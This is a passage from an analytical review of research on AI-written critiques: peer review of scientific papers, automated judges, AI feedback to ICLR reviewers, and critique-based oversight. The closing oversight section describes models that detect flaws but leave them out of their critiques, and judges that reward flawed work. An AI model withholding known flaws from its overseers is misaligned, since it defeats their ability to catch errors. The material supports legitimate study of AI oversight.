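Raters judged a larger share of GPT-5.2's criticisms incorrect than of the top-rated human's. However, about 44% of the human's criticisms were correct but minor, compared with 28% of GPT-5.2's, so a larger share of GPT-5.2's were both correct and significant. Evidence hardly affected the result, because raters nearly always accepted the support for a criticism they considered significant.

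The instructions could explain this difference. The prompt told the models to make at most five criticisms, rank them by importance and leave out minor or cosmetic issues. The human reviewers had no such limit, and journals usually want reviewers to report small errors such as a mislabelled axis. Kim and colleagues describe the cap as a stricter bar for the AI reviewers and say that averaging by paper removes the asymmetry. Averaging stops long reviews from dominating the total, but every small point still lowers a human reviewer's percentage.

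If correct but minor criticisms are excluded, 85% of the top-rated human's remaining criticisms are fully positive, compared with 81% of GPT-5.2's. GPT-5.2's lead therefore comes entirely from making fewer minor points. That is useful to a busy editor, but a human reviewer could probably also leave out most minor points if asked.

An author who counts useful criticisms might well prefer the human review. Averaged over the scientists' 109 rating sheets, the top-rated human made roughly ten criticisms per review, of which five were fully positive, while GPT-5.2 made about four, of which 2.4 were. GPT-5.2 also did less well in the scientists' overall verdicts than in the percentages. They rated its review at least as good as the top-rated human's in 48.6% of cases, and the other two models' reviews did as well in less than a third. This is still a good result for GPT-5.2, since its single review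 was compared with the best of up to three human ones. Its review was rated at least as good as the lowest-rated human's in 73.4% of cases.

### Could the raters tell which reviews were AI?

The raters knew which reviews came from AI. The survey on each rating sheet named "AI Reviewer 1", "2" and "3", and many of the raters' comments on individual criticisms refer to "the AI". The format alone would have revealed the source. Each AI criticism had a title, a main point, the criterion it fell under, and quoted passages with several sentences of comment on each, while a human criticism was a plain paragraph.

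Knowing the source could have pushed the ratings either way. Livaudais and Iourovitski found that raters gave lower scores when told AI might be involved. The format probably helped the models on significance as well as evidence. One AI criticism of a chemistry paper calls an omission "a material reproducibility risk, not a minor implementation detail", which practically gives the rater the answer on significance. A human reviewer of the same paper only suggested adding another method to the comparison in a figure. Rewriting all the criticisms in one template, as Zancanaro and colleagues did with cardiology reviews, would have removed some of this advantage.

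### When a second scientist rated the same criticism

A second scientist rated 908 of the criticisms, from 27 of the papers, and the two raters agreed on significance in only 59.9% of cases. They would have agreed in about 42% if each had assigned labels at random at their usual rates. This is a problem for the headline result because GPT-5.2's lead depends on the significance ratings.

Both scientists rated 277 of the 908 criticisms (31%) fully positive. In the table above, individual scientists gave that rating about 46% of the time. If the 27 papers are typical, about a third of the criticisms that one scientist rates fully positive would not get that rating from another.

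Random disagreement doesn't favour either side, though. The same scientist rated all the reviews of a given paper, so a strict rater lowered all their scores, and chance differences partly cancel out over 82 papers. The remaining differences make the result less precise, and the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2's lead runs from 3 to 20 percentage points. But averaging can't remove a bias that most raters share, such as being persuaded by a confident explanation of why a point matters.

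Agreement on correctness was higher mostly because raters accepted most criticisms. When one scientist marked a criticism incorrect, the other agreed only 36% of the time. Even so, the published agreement figures imply that both scientists rejected 25 of the 340 AI criticisms (7.4%) and 11 of the 568 human ones (1.9%). Counting a criticism as wrong only when both scientists reject it therefore strengthens the finding that AI reviewers are wrong more often, unless both scientists were more willing to reject criticisms they knew came from a model.

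### How much the reviewers repeated one another

Kim and colleagues also estimated how often two criticisms from different reviewers made the same point about the same target, meaning the part of the paper being criticised. If one reviewer says that Figure 2 lacks error bars and another says its colours are hard to tell apart, they share a target but make different points. The estimate was 20.9% for pairs of criticisms from two AI models, 3.4% for pairs from two people, and 5.1% for pairs from one AI model and one person.

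The sixfold difference between AI and human pairs results partly from the cap. If two reviewers share three points and each makes four criticisms, 3 of the 16 possible pairs match, or 19%. If each makes nine, 3 of 81 match, or 3.7%. Short lists of the most important problems also naturally overlap more than long lists that mention typos.

A fairer measure is the share of criticisms that nobody else on a panel made. On the 53 papers with three human and three AI reviews, the three AI reviewers together made an average of 12.7 criticisms, of which 3.1 were unique (24%). The three humans made 25.8, of which 11.5 were unique (45%). The true gap is probably wider, because the LLM judge sometimes wrongly matches two criticisms. This lowers the human figure more, since each human criticism is compared with more others. The AI reviewers repeated one another more than the humans did, but not necessarily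 six times as much.

Whether two criticisms are the same is also debatable. One paper claimed that a machine learning model trained on 133 structures beat a rival trained on 133,500. Claude and Gemini both objected that the paper didn't compare the two models at the same training size. GPT-5.2 objected that the test data might contain near-copies of the training data. Kim and colleagues describe the underlying concern as identical, but answering Claude and Gemini would take one new experiment, and answering GPT-5.2 would take a different one.

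AI reviewers agreed with human reviewers more often on what to comment on than on what was wrong with it. A single AI reviewer made about 27% of a human reviewer's criticisms, and another human made 26%. Together, the three AI reviewers commented on the same target as 83% of the human criticisms, but they made the same criticism for only 46% of all the human criticisms.

Among the AI criticisms, 26% had no human counterpart. Scientists rated 48% of these fully positive, so about one in eight AI criticisms was both new and fully positive, or roughly one for every two AI reviews. The 26% figure is uncertain because each AI criticism had about 25 chances to be matched to a human one by mistake, and Kim and colleagues estimated the judge's false-match rate from only three errors in 94 pairs.

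They also simulated panels that mixed human and AI reviewers, and counted the criticisms that were both fully positive and raised by only one panel member. Three humans averaged 3.9 per paper, as did two humans with one AI reviewer, compared with 3.5 for one human with two AI reviewers and 1.8 for three AI reviewers. This supports including one AI reviewer, but the count is unfair to panels whose members agree, because a fatal flaw that all three reviewers notice counts as zero useful points instead of one. Counting every distinct point once would give the three AI reviewers at least 3.7 and the three humans at least 6.3, so the humans would probably still be ahead.

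### Too severe more often than false

The scientists could also comment on the criticisms they rated. Kim and colleagues sorted 260 complaints about the AI reviewers into 16 kinds of weakness. The most common, with 54 comments, was not knowing what is normal in a field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not documenting its analysis well enough for outsiders to reproduce it. The expert agreed that the information was missing but called the criticism irrelevant, because CERN keeps such material internally and nobody expects authors to publish it. Claude criticised an ecology paper for making global projections from models whose main variables explained only 5% to 36% of the variation, but the expert considered 36% impressive for ecology.

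Another 46 comments were about demands too harsh or outside the paper's scope. For example, Claude objected that a study of brain disorders relied on gene data from healthy donors. This was true, but the authors could not realistically have fixed it.

In 37 comments, scientists complained that the AI reviewer had called something missing when it was in the paper, as with the air pollution study. Kim and colleagues blame the way the agents summarise earlier material during long tasks, but they did not test this, and one of their examples has a simpler explanation. Gemini said that a paper on a new MRI scanner didn't describe its imaging methods. The paper did describe them, and the expert thought Gemini had missed them because they had no subheading.

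Some criticisms were vague or badly proportioned. GPT-5.2 opened its review of the MRI paper with what the expert described as six paragraphs on biological effects, although the paper was about imaging technology. In other cases the reviewer identified a problem but didn't suggest what to do about it.

Nine comments were about evidence that didn't exist when the authors wrote. In one, Claude used a 2024 study to dispute a claim in a 2022 manuscript. The expert thought the objection was fine but marked it incorrect because of the date, so comments marked "incorrect" weren't always false. In another case, Claude cited the published version of the paper it was reviewing, even though Kim and colleagues had blocked the main publisher sites. The models' training data may also have included some of the published papers, or even the human reviews, which would make the models look better than they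 would on a new manuscript.

Excessive demands and ignorance of field norms account for 100 of the 260 complaints, far more than misreadings do. An editor can catch a misreading by checking the criticism against the paper, but needs to know the field to recognise a true criticism that doesn't matter.

These are counts of optional comments, so they don't show how often each mistake occurs. They also don't support Kim and colleagues' claim that human reviewers lack these weaknesses, because the classification covers only comments about AI reviewers. Human reviewers do have some of them. In LazyReview, their most common kind of lazy criticism was an unjustified demand for more experiments.

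The scientists also praised the AI reviewers, most often for statistical rigour and for reading the authors' code. In reviewing a paper on predicting how proteins interact, GPT-5.2 found that the code used the test data to choose the best version of the model, which makes the reported accuracy too high. The expert confirmed this from the code, where the variable holding the test score was named as if the score came from separate validation data.

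### Replacing the scientists with a model

Repeating this study for every new model would be expensive, so Kim and colleagues turned the ratings into PeerReview Bench, an automated test that covers 78 of the 82 papers and uses an LLM judge in place of the scientists. Precision here is the share of a model's criticisms that the judge considers fully positive, a stricter standard than correctness alone. Recall is the share of the fully positive human criticisms that the model also makes.

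| Model | Fully positive, according to scientists | Precision, according to the LLM judge | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60.0% | 88.9% | 32.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.1% | 75.5% | 38.4% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 50.2% | 53.4% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 93.8% | 26.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 71.5% | 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | – | 76.8% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 59.6% | 13.9% |

The judge's precision score was 29 points higher than the scientists' for GPT-5.2, 22 points higher for Claude and only 3 points higher for Gemini. The benchmark used a later version of the agent software, but that is unlikely to explain such uneven differences. The precision scores are therefore a poor guide to which company's model writes better criticisms. These models also all came out before June 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of how well today's best models perform.

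Kim and colleagues tested three models as judges. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, agreed with a scientist about whether a criticism was correct in 87.9% of cases, slightly more often than a second scientist did. But AI judges agreed with one another about significance 85% to 89% of the time and with scientists only 54% to 65% of the time, so they seem to share a standard that differs from the scientists'.

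A judge with high overall agreement on correctness can still accept many false criticisms. GPT-5.4, another of the judges, accepted 13 of the 36 criticisms that both scientists had rejected. Kim and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.4 is more lenient towards AI criticisms, since 10 of the 13 came from AI reviewers. But AI reviewers also wrote 25 of the 36, so GPT-5.4 accepted 40% of the false AI criticisms and 27% of the false human ones. With so few cases, that difference could easily be due to chance.

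GPT-5.4 also rejected many correct criticisms, often because it found something in the paper that partly answered them. For example, it rejected Gemini's criticism about the sampling rate because the authors might have used different code in their experiments. Both scientists thought the criticism was valid because readers could check only the supplied code.

The recall scores are low partly because of the five-criticism cap, since the average paper has ten fully positive human criticisms. With the cap raised to 15, GPT-5.4 made 7.4 criticisms per paper instead of 3.6, and its recall rose from 26.6% to 42.3% with no loss of precision. But more criticisms sometimes come with lower precision. OpenAIReview, a public service that runs on Claude Opus 4.7, made 18.6 criticisms per paper with a precision of 57.6%, compared with 71.5% for the same model under the five-criticism cap.

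### Checking premises and sorting by function

The correctness rating applies to a criticism's main point as a whole. *ReviewScore* (2025), by Ryu, Jang and colleagues, breaks criticisms down further into the premises they depend on. According to Kim and colleagues' account, 15 graduate students in AI annotated 657 questions, claims and arguments from reviews of 40 ICLR papers, along with 1,748 underlying premises. The aim was to find questions that the reviewed paper already answers and criticisms that rest on false premises.

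Claude's objection to the air pollution study, for example, has two main premises: that climate models underestimate pollution in regions such as China, which is true, and that the authors did not correct for this, which is false. A rater who writes out the premises knows what to look up, and two raters who disagree can see exactly where. However, the method doesn't measure a criticism's importance. GPT-5.2's complaint about the particle physics paper would pass because the information was in fact missing. The check is also hard to automate. Yang and colleagues report that language models agreed only moderately with the expert labels in *ReviewScore*.

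Yang and colleagues' own comparison of human and AI reviews, described earlier, sorted criticisms by function and did not assess whether they were true. It covered 321,245 criticisms from human reviews of 11,560 submissions and 155,738 from Gemma3-27B, an open model small enough to run on a university computing cluster. They classed 45% of the human criticisms and 38% of Gemma's as higher-order, meaning that the criticism concerned a paper's ideas, contribution or awareness of its own limits rather than its facts or procedures. They also scored how fully each criticism was argued, from 1 for a bare claim to 5 for one that dealt with a counterargument. Human criticisms averaged 1.58 and Gemma's 1.75.

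On a sample of 600 papers, a prompt that asked for expert concerns raised Gemma's argument score from 1.77 to 2.96, but its share of higher-order criticisms rose only from 38% to 41%. The share that were both higher-order and explicitly reasoned, which Yang and colleagues call "expert-like", rose from 12% to 38%, compared with 9% for the human reviewers. Nobody checked whether the criticisms were true, so these increases may not reflect better judgment.

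The argument scores are also the least reliable part of the study. Gemma labelled both its own reviews and the human ones. When people checked 150 criticisms, their agreement with Gemma on whether a criticism contained explicit reasoning had a kappa of only 0.31. Another model, Qwen3-32B, reached 0.73 on the same question. But most of the main differences between human and AI reviews remained when Qwen labelled the reviews or wrote the AI ones.

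Yang and colleagues' results seem to conflict with those of Kim and colleagues, who found that AI criticisms were more often significant. But the two studies used very different models, instructions and definitions. For example, GPT-5.2 found that the protein paper used its test data to choose a model. This would probably count as a procedural criticism in Yang and colleagues' scheme, even though the paper's main results depend on it.

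## Do critiques improve papers, reviews or decisions?

A rating of a critique is at best a prediction of whether it will help. A critique's usefulness is its effect, so measuring it requires comparing the outcome with what would have happened without the critique.

A useful critique can have three outcomes: the reader says it helped, the reader changes the work, and the work or the decision about it improves. One doesn't guarantee the next. The researchers who ran the drug trial could thank the reviewer for noticing the 90 missing patients and do nothing. They could add a sentence about dropouts to the discussion, which changes the paper without fixing the result. They could also follow a mistaken suggestion and replace a sound analysis with a worse one. Most studies of AI critiques stop at readers' opinions or counts of changes, because both are much easier to collect than evidence of improvement.

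### What readers say

*Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* (Liang et al., 2023) was an early survey of 308 researchers from 110 institutions who received GPT-4 feedback on their own papers. Of these, 57.4% found the feedback helpful, and 82.4% found it more useful than feedback from at least some human reviewers. Anyone who has ever received a careless review could truthfully say the latter, so the 82.4% is less impressive than it sounds. Authors also tend to prefer reviews that favour their papers.

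The AAAI pilot collected opinions during a real review process. Its AI system examined each paper in five stages, covering the story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code and search the web, and it criticised and revised its draft review. Biswas and colleagues tested the system on 783 planted errors and found that it reported 63.9% of them, compared with 42.9% for a single prompt. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewer.

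Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires, each about one human or AI review. On a scale from −2 to 2, AI reviews outscored human reviews most on identifying technical errors (by 0.67 points) and raising points the respondent had not considered (by 0.61). Their largest disadvantage was that they overemphasised minor issues more (by 0.38). Of the respondents, 53.9% judged the AI reviews useful and 20.2% judged them not useful.

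The gaps between the ratings of AI and human reviews may partly reflect who answered the survey. Authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews, and authors may grade more harshly than committee members. Participation was voluntary, and authors returned 575 questionnaires about the AI reviews of 22,977 papers.

In the AAAI survey, 46.6% of committee members agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human reviewer would have had difficulty catching, but only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. The survey didn't ask whether human reviews had changed anyone's mind, so there is no direct benchmark. Still, 13.8% may be a respectable figure, since reading the other committee's reviews led to a concession in only 7% of responses in the NeurIPS 2021 experiment.

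We also can't tell from the pilot whether the AI reviews led to better decisions, because every paper that reached full review got one. If the organisers had withheld the AI review from a random tenth of the papers, they could at least have measured its effect on scores and acceptances.

### Scoring usefulness from the text

Surveys are slow and depend on who replies, so some researchers try to predict usefulness from the words of a comment. Sadallah, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2025), in *The Good, the Bad and the Constructive*, built a dataset called RevUtil for this purpose. Three people scored 1,430 comments from the weakness sections of reviews, using four scales from 1 to 5:

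- Actionability is how clearly the comment tells authors what to do.
- Grounding and specificity is how clearly it identifies a part of the paper and what is wrong there.
- Verifiability is how well it supports its claims with reasoning, common knowledge or references.
- Helpfulness is the rater's overall judgment of its value to the authors.

The scoring guide for actionability reproduced in *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation* (2026) gives more weight to concreteness than to directness. A comment scores 3 if it states an action but leaves the authors unsure how to carry it out, and 4 if it only implies the action but makes the details clear. One reviewer complained that "the number of baselines is a bit small", meaning the authors had compared their method with too few others. This comment scored 2 because the authors could tell that they should add comparisons but not which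 ones.

The raters' weighted kappas ranged from 0.44 for grounding to 0.61 for actionability. Other raters might agree less, because one of the three was the study's main author and the team chose the other two for how closely their scores matched the team's own.

A more serious problem is that the raters saw only the comment, not the paper. The false objection in the invented critique of the readmission model would score well for actionability because it recommends testing the model on patients from a separate hospital, which the authors had already done. To check whether the paper was needed, Sadallah and colleagues had GPT-4o score 100 comments with access to it. GPT-4o's scores then matched the human scores less well, except for verifiability. But the human raters hadn't seen the paper, so this check can't show that the paper is unnecessary.

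They also compared human reviews of 20 papers with reviews by GPT-4. A small model they trained to predict RevUtil scores rated the human comments significantly higher on three of the four scales, but when the first author rated the same comments, none of the differences was significant. The claim that AI reviews are less useful therefore depends on the automatic scorer, whose agreement with human raters was only 0.35 to 0.53, and on GPT-4, which is now very old.

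Other researchers already use this scorer. *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (2026) applies it to reviews from several conferences and years, and Fang and colleagues used it as one of the three automatic judges of ProReviewer. *ActReview* (2026) takes a better approach. Two annotators separately judged whether a weakness was really present in the paper and whether the proposed remedy was technically sound, though a sound remedy helps only if the author adopts it. Their weighted kappas were 0.74 and 0.68, so checking comments against the paper need not make raters less consistent.

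### AI feedback on reviews at ICLR

The largest trial to measure changes, reported in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, tested critiques of reviews rather than papers. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) built an AI system that sent ICLR 2025 reviewers suggestions for improving their reviews. They randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews were eligible for feedback.

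An hour after a reviewer posted an eligible review, the system checked it for vague or unjustified comments, questions already answered in the paper, and unprofessional remarks. It used five calls to Claude Sonnet 3.5. Two independently drafted suggestions, and a third merged their lists. A fourth checked every quotation and factual claim against the paper and removed nitpicks, and a fifth matched each suggestion with the comment it was about.

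The suggestions then had to pass four automated tests, which rejected any that only praised the reviewer, addressed the paper's authors by mistake, restated the reviewer's comment or had the wrong format. After a failure the system started again, and after a second failure it sent nothing. None of the tests checked whether a suggestion was true, so accuracy depended on the fourth model call. The system was cautious about correcting reviewers' misunderstandings and rarely did so. Most suggestions were to make comments more specific.

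The study's title mentions 20,000 reviews. The researchers selected 22,467 reviews and sent feedback on 18,946 of them. Of the rest, 2,692 needed no feedback, and the suggestions for 829 failed the tests.

Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% updated their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. This comparison slightly favours the feedback because it excludes reviews that were selected for feedback but were already good, while keeping similar reviews in the control group. At least 22.4% of all the selected reviews changed, so the feedback raised the update rate by at least 13 percentage points. This is strong evidence that AI critiques can get people to change their work.

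There is less evidence that the changes were improvements. Two AI researchers compared 100 pairs of original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revision 89% of the time. Sadallah and colleagues describe these raters as the papers' authors, which would be a different kind of evidence. The pairs came only from reviewers who had received three or four suggestions and adopted more than 60% of them. The 89% therefore applies to the reviewers who followed the advice most closely, while nearly three-quarters of recipients changed nothing. Updated reviews also grew by an average of 80 words, which may have led the raters to prefer them.

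In some of the published examples, the revisions may have added little. One reviewer complained that a paper on image recognition tested only classification. The system proposed two questions about how the method might work on other visual tasks, and the reviewer pasted both into the review word for word. The new version gives the authors more to respond to, but the reviewer may not have thought any harder about the paper. Another reviewer asked how a method performed on the language model Llama. When the system pointed to a table with the answer, the reviewer asked about a newer version of Llama instead. That may be a good question, or it may be the kind of reflexive request for more experiments that LazyReview classifies as lazy.

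The feedback slightly increased discussion. Authors' replies were 6% longer when the system had selected the review for feedback, and reviewers' responses were 5.5% longer. On average, reviewers changed their scores no more than in the control group. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% for the rest, but the difference was not significant. With roughly 7,700 and 3,850 papers in the two groups, the true difference could plausibly range from slightly below zero to about 3 percentage points.

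Acceptance rates are a poor measure of decision quality. If better reviews led a committee to reject a flawed paper it would otherwise have accepted and accept a good paper it would otherwise have rejected, its decisions would improve but the acceptance rate would stay the same.

### Sending critiques to authors

*Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether authors change their papers after receiving AI feedback. In 2024, the researchers emailed authors links to AI feedback on 15,542 preprints, which included a review, alternative titles and a grammar check. They sent nothing for another 15,478 preprints. Over the next month, papers in the feedback group averaged 0.044 new versions, compared with 0.039 for the others.

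The researchers correctly describe this as a 12.55% increase, but it amounts to about one extra revision for every 200 papers. The average includes authors who never opened the email, so the effect on those who read the feedback was probably larger. But any email about a preprint might remind its author to upload a corrected version, so the feedback itself may not explain the whole increase. Wang and colleagues considered sending the control group an email without feedback, but thought authors would dismiss it as spam.

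The researchers also compared the text of old and new versions, but nobody judged whether the new versions were better. The feedback group made somewhat more substantive changes, though this result was exploratory and the researchers call the increase only "directional".

Authors sometimes describe bigger changes. PAT, an AI assistant, gave authors feedback before they submitted papers to ICML 2026. In a retrospective, ICML reports that this feedback enabled authors to fix theoretical gaps and run new experiments. These accounts are encouraging, but the authors might have found some of the gaps themselves, and a new experiment doesn't always make a paper's conclusions more reliable.

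### The ICML policy experiment

ICML also ran a large experiment on reviewers' use of AI. Its 2026 ban, mentioned earlier, applied to only some reviewers. A permissive policy let others use language models to understand papers and polish their own writing, but not to judge a paper or draft criticisms. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two policies using two separate randomisations.

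For the first, they took 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy and moved a random 10% of them to the ban. For the second, they randomly assigned 1,920 reviewers to one policy or the other. They then compared reviews of the same paper, using the 940 papers that had at least one of these reviewers from each group.

Area chairs rated the reviews from 0 to 6, with descriptions similar to those on the seven-point scale that Goldberg and colleagues used at NeurIPS. To adjust for strict and lenient area chairs, the researchers converted each rating into the number of standard deviations it was above or below that area chair's average.

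| Outcome | Papers under the ban | Papers under the permissive policy | Permissive minus ban, same paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% | – |
| Average paper score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 | 0.002 |
| Reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 | 0.004 |
| Review length (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 | 199 |
| Quality rating (standardised) | −0.05 | 0.03 | −0.007 |

The permissive policy made reviews 5.5% to 7% longer and had almost no effect on scores or acceptance rates. Quality ratings were 0.08 higher for papers under the permissive policy, but adjusting for length halved that difference, and it disappeared when the researchers compared reviews of the same paper. One possible reason is that the first randomisation assigned papers, not reviewers. Papers under the ban went to a pool that included reviewers who had asked for the ban, while the other pool included reviewers who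 wanted to use AI, and these two groups may differ in other ways. The comparison within papers avoids this problem but is less precise, and its confidence interval (−0.112 to 0.097) includes 0.08.

The rating scale is also a questionable measure of usefulness. The top score is for reviews that substantially help the authors or the decision, but area chairs usually give it without seeing what the authors do with the review. A score of 0 is for generic or dismissive reviews and for any review that "appears to be fully LLM-generated". An area chair who follows this literally would give even a correct and important critique a 0 if it read like LLM output, which could hide a benefit of AI use.

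### What the ban did not prevent

In an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, compared with 91.5% of those under the permissive policy. The two groups' AI use therefore differed by about 69 percentage points, not 100. If the policy affected reviews only through AI use, the effect of using AI would be about 1.4 times the measured effect of the policy. The effect on paper scores would still be close to zero.

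However, people may not admit to breaking a rule, and the survey excluded reviewers whom the organisers had already caught doing so. Kim, Deng and colleagues also ran samples of the reviews through Pangram's detector. Among the randomly assigned reviewers, it classified 48.2% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the permissive policy, a difference of only about 13 points.

In the comparison within papers, the confidence interval for the policy's effect on scores runs from −0.067 to 0.071. Dividing by the smaller gap, 0.128, gives an interval of about −0.5 to 0.55 on a six-point scale for the effect of having AI write some or all of a review. A half-point change would matter for many papers near the acceptance threshold. The calculation is only rough because Pangram's labels are imperfect, but it shows that AI-written text could have a sizeable effect on scores even if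 the policy's effect is near zero.

Both policies told reviewers to form their own judgments, so the experiment was not designed to compare AI-written reviews with human ones. In the survey, 36.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy admitted at least one forbidden use, such as asking a model for a paper's strengths and weaknesses. An earlier study, *The AI Review Lottery* (2025) by Russo, Horta Ribeiro and Davidson, linked AI-assisted reviews at ICLR 2024 to higher scores and acceptance rates. Reviewers there chose whether to use AI, so those who did may already have been more lenient. Both results could also be right, because the Pangram figures suggest that ICML's policies only modestly changed the amount of AI-written text.

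The survey is another reason to distrust opinions as a measure of usefulness. Among reviewers who had used AI, 76.2% said it improved their reviews, but area chairs saw no difference on average between the two groups' reviews of the same papers. Some reviewers may have noticed improvements that the area chairs missed. Others may have mistaken an easier job for a better result, since 76.3% also said AI saved them time.

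### A trial that measures improvement

To find out whether critiques improve papers, researchers would need to randomise papers and then judge the final versions. They could do this well at a journal that has just asked authors to revise, because nearly all of those authors will produce a new version. Within each field, the researchers could randomly assign papers to receive only the journal's usual reviews, or those reviews plus one critique from either an AI model or a human expert. All groups would have the same deadline and page limit. The researchers would count every paper in its original group, even if its authors ignored the extra critique or withdrew.

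Authors shouldn't know whether the extra critique comes from a person or a model. An editor could rewrite both kinds in the same template and limit each to, say, five criticisms. Authors who get no extra critique can't be blinded this way, but a short checklist of reporting requirements would similarly remind them to look over the paper. The researchers should also ask all authors whether they used AI themselves, since many would do so.

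New experts would then see the original and revised versions of each paper in random order, without dates, marked changes or the authors' letters to the editor, and judge which version better supports its main conclusions. The experts will often guess which version is newer and may prefer it for that reason. Papers without an extra critique show the size of this preference, because their authors revise too. The trial would measure how much more often the experts prefer the revision in the groups with an extra critique than in the group without one.

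A second panel should list the serious flaws in every original paper before anyone writes the extra critiques. If the panel worked from the critiques instead, the count of fixed flaws would favour whichever critic had contributed the most flaws to the list. The panel should also check the revised papers for new flaws, without knowing which group each paper came from. The trial could then count how many of the listed flaws the authors fixed and how many new ones they introduced.

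A standard formula gives a rough idea of the number of papers required. If judges also score each final version, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level needs about

papers per group = 15.7 / (*r* × *d*²)

where *d* is the average improvement in standard deviations of true paper quality, and *r* is the reliability of the judges' average score. With three judges per paper and the reliability of 0.61 calculated earlier, detecting an improvement of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 640 papers per group. Adjusting for the scores of the original versions would reduce that number.

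An email campaign like Wang and colleagues' would be impractical for this trial. If it led to one extra revised paper in every 200, and each revision improved the paper by one standard deviation, the average improvement would be only 0.005 standard deviations. Detecting that would take more than 600,000 papers per group, even with perfectly reliable judges.

Testing whether critiques improve decisions requires a different trial, in which authors don't revise and only the committee's information changes. A conference could show the committee the AI reviews for a random half of its papers and hide them for the rest. A separate panel of eight or more experts, who haven't seen the AI reviews, would evaluate a sample from each half. If critiques help, the committee's decisions should match the panel's more often for papers whose AI reviews it saw. The panel can be wrong, so the sample should include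 some papers with fatal errors that the researchers have already confirmed.

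## What do these results imply for oversight that relies on AI critiques?

In critique-based oversight, a model produces work such as a program, a summary or a research plan, and a second model, or another copy of the first, writes a critique of it. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, then reads both and accepts or rejects the work. Developers may use the verdict once, for example to decide whether to run a program, or use it to train the first model to produce work the judge accepts. If the judge accepts flawed work during training, the model is rewarded for the flaw and may learn to repeat it.

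The judge is in much the same position as a journal editor with a single reviewer, and a critique is again useful if it leads to a better decision. Oversight is easier to study than peer review in one respect, because researchers can choose tasks with known answers, such as programs that pass or fail a set of tests. They then don't need a panel of experts to decide whether the judge was right.

### Early tests on summaries and code

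In 2022, Saunders and colleagues trained language models to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticise such summaries. They asked paid labelers to write every criticism of a summary they could think of. Some labelers also saw eight of the model's critiques, which they could copy, edit or ignore. People had deliberately hidden a flaw in some of the summaries and recorded what it was. Labelers found this flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it. Each figure has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be chance.

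AI assistance did not noticeably lower the precision of labelers' criticisms. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted labelers' criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted labelers'. But the test included no summaries known to be sound. Assisted labelers found fault with 78% of ordinary model-written summaries, compared with 54% for unassisted labelers, and these figures don't show how many of the extra complaints were about good summaries.

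Saunders and colleagues also measured the gap between the flaws a model can detect and the flaws it mentions. They had a model write two answers to each question and chose between them in two ways. In the first, the model predicted how likely each answer was to contain a flaw, and they kept the answer with the lower probability. In the second, the model criticised both answers, a person judged how severe each criticised flaw was, and they kept the answer with the milder one. If the predictions pick better answers than the critiques do, the model has information about flaws that it leaves out of its critiques.

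That happened with summaries and logic puzzles, and for summaries the gap did not shrink in larger models. Critiques did better on addition and reading-comprehension questions. A gap can arise without the model hiding anything, because the model may recognise the style of a careless writer and predict a flaw without being able to identify one. In either case, the judge gets a mild critique of a bad answer and may be reassured by it.

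Two years later, McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The contractors were supposed to use only bugs that an AI critic missed at least once in three attempts. Contractors who rated critiques of the programs could see these descriptions. They agreed more about whether a critique included the known bug than about its other qualities. Similarly, raters in the BMJ trial counted planted errors more consistently than they scored quality.

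The team used such ratings to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes critiques. It caught many more inserted bugs than experienced contractors, although the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. People who started from a CriticGPT draft wrote more complete critiques than people working alone, and included fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT did by itself.

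To control the trade-off between finding bugs and inventing them, the team generated 28 candidate critiques and picked the one with the highest score, calculated as predicted quality plus a bonus for each passage criticised. A larger bonus gives a longer critique. They didn't know which bonus size would be best for training, because testing each one would have meant collecting ratings and training a model again.

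A negative result in the paper's appendix is more relevant to oversight than any of these successes. McAleese and colleagues gave contractors pairs of solutions to hard programming problems, one that passed all the tests and one that failed. The contractors had 20 minutes, could not run the code, and saw an AI critique of each solution. The critiques did not significantly help them pick the right one. The critic couldn't spot the bugs in these solutions, and the team suspects this was because far more computation had gone into finding the solutions than into writing the critiques. The critic was also an early version without the search procedure. Still, a critic that can find inserted bugs in everyday code won't necessarily help judges with hard decisions.

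### Scoring the correction

Some benchmarks for AI critics require a critique that ends in a verdict on whether a solution is correct, but score only the verdict. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had people rate the quality of critiques from one such benchmark.

| | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High-quality critique** | 55.3% | 14.6% | 69.9% |
| **Low-quality critique** | 26.0% | 4.1% | 30.1% |

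The verdict was correct for 86% of the low-quality critiques and only 79% of the high-quality ones, so verdict accuracy was not a useful measure of the reasoning. A critic can correctly guess that a solution is wrong but misidentify the error.

Tang and colleagues instead have the model criticise a solution and write a corrected version, then measure the share of final answers that are correct. Half of the original solutions are correct, so a model that changes nothing scores 50%. GPT-4o averaged 55.1% over eight sets of questions, and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, averaged 65.6%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 30.5% because it spoiled more correct answers than it repaired wrong ones, a problem that a test made only of wrong solutions could not have revealed.

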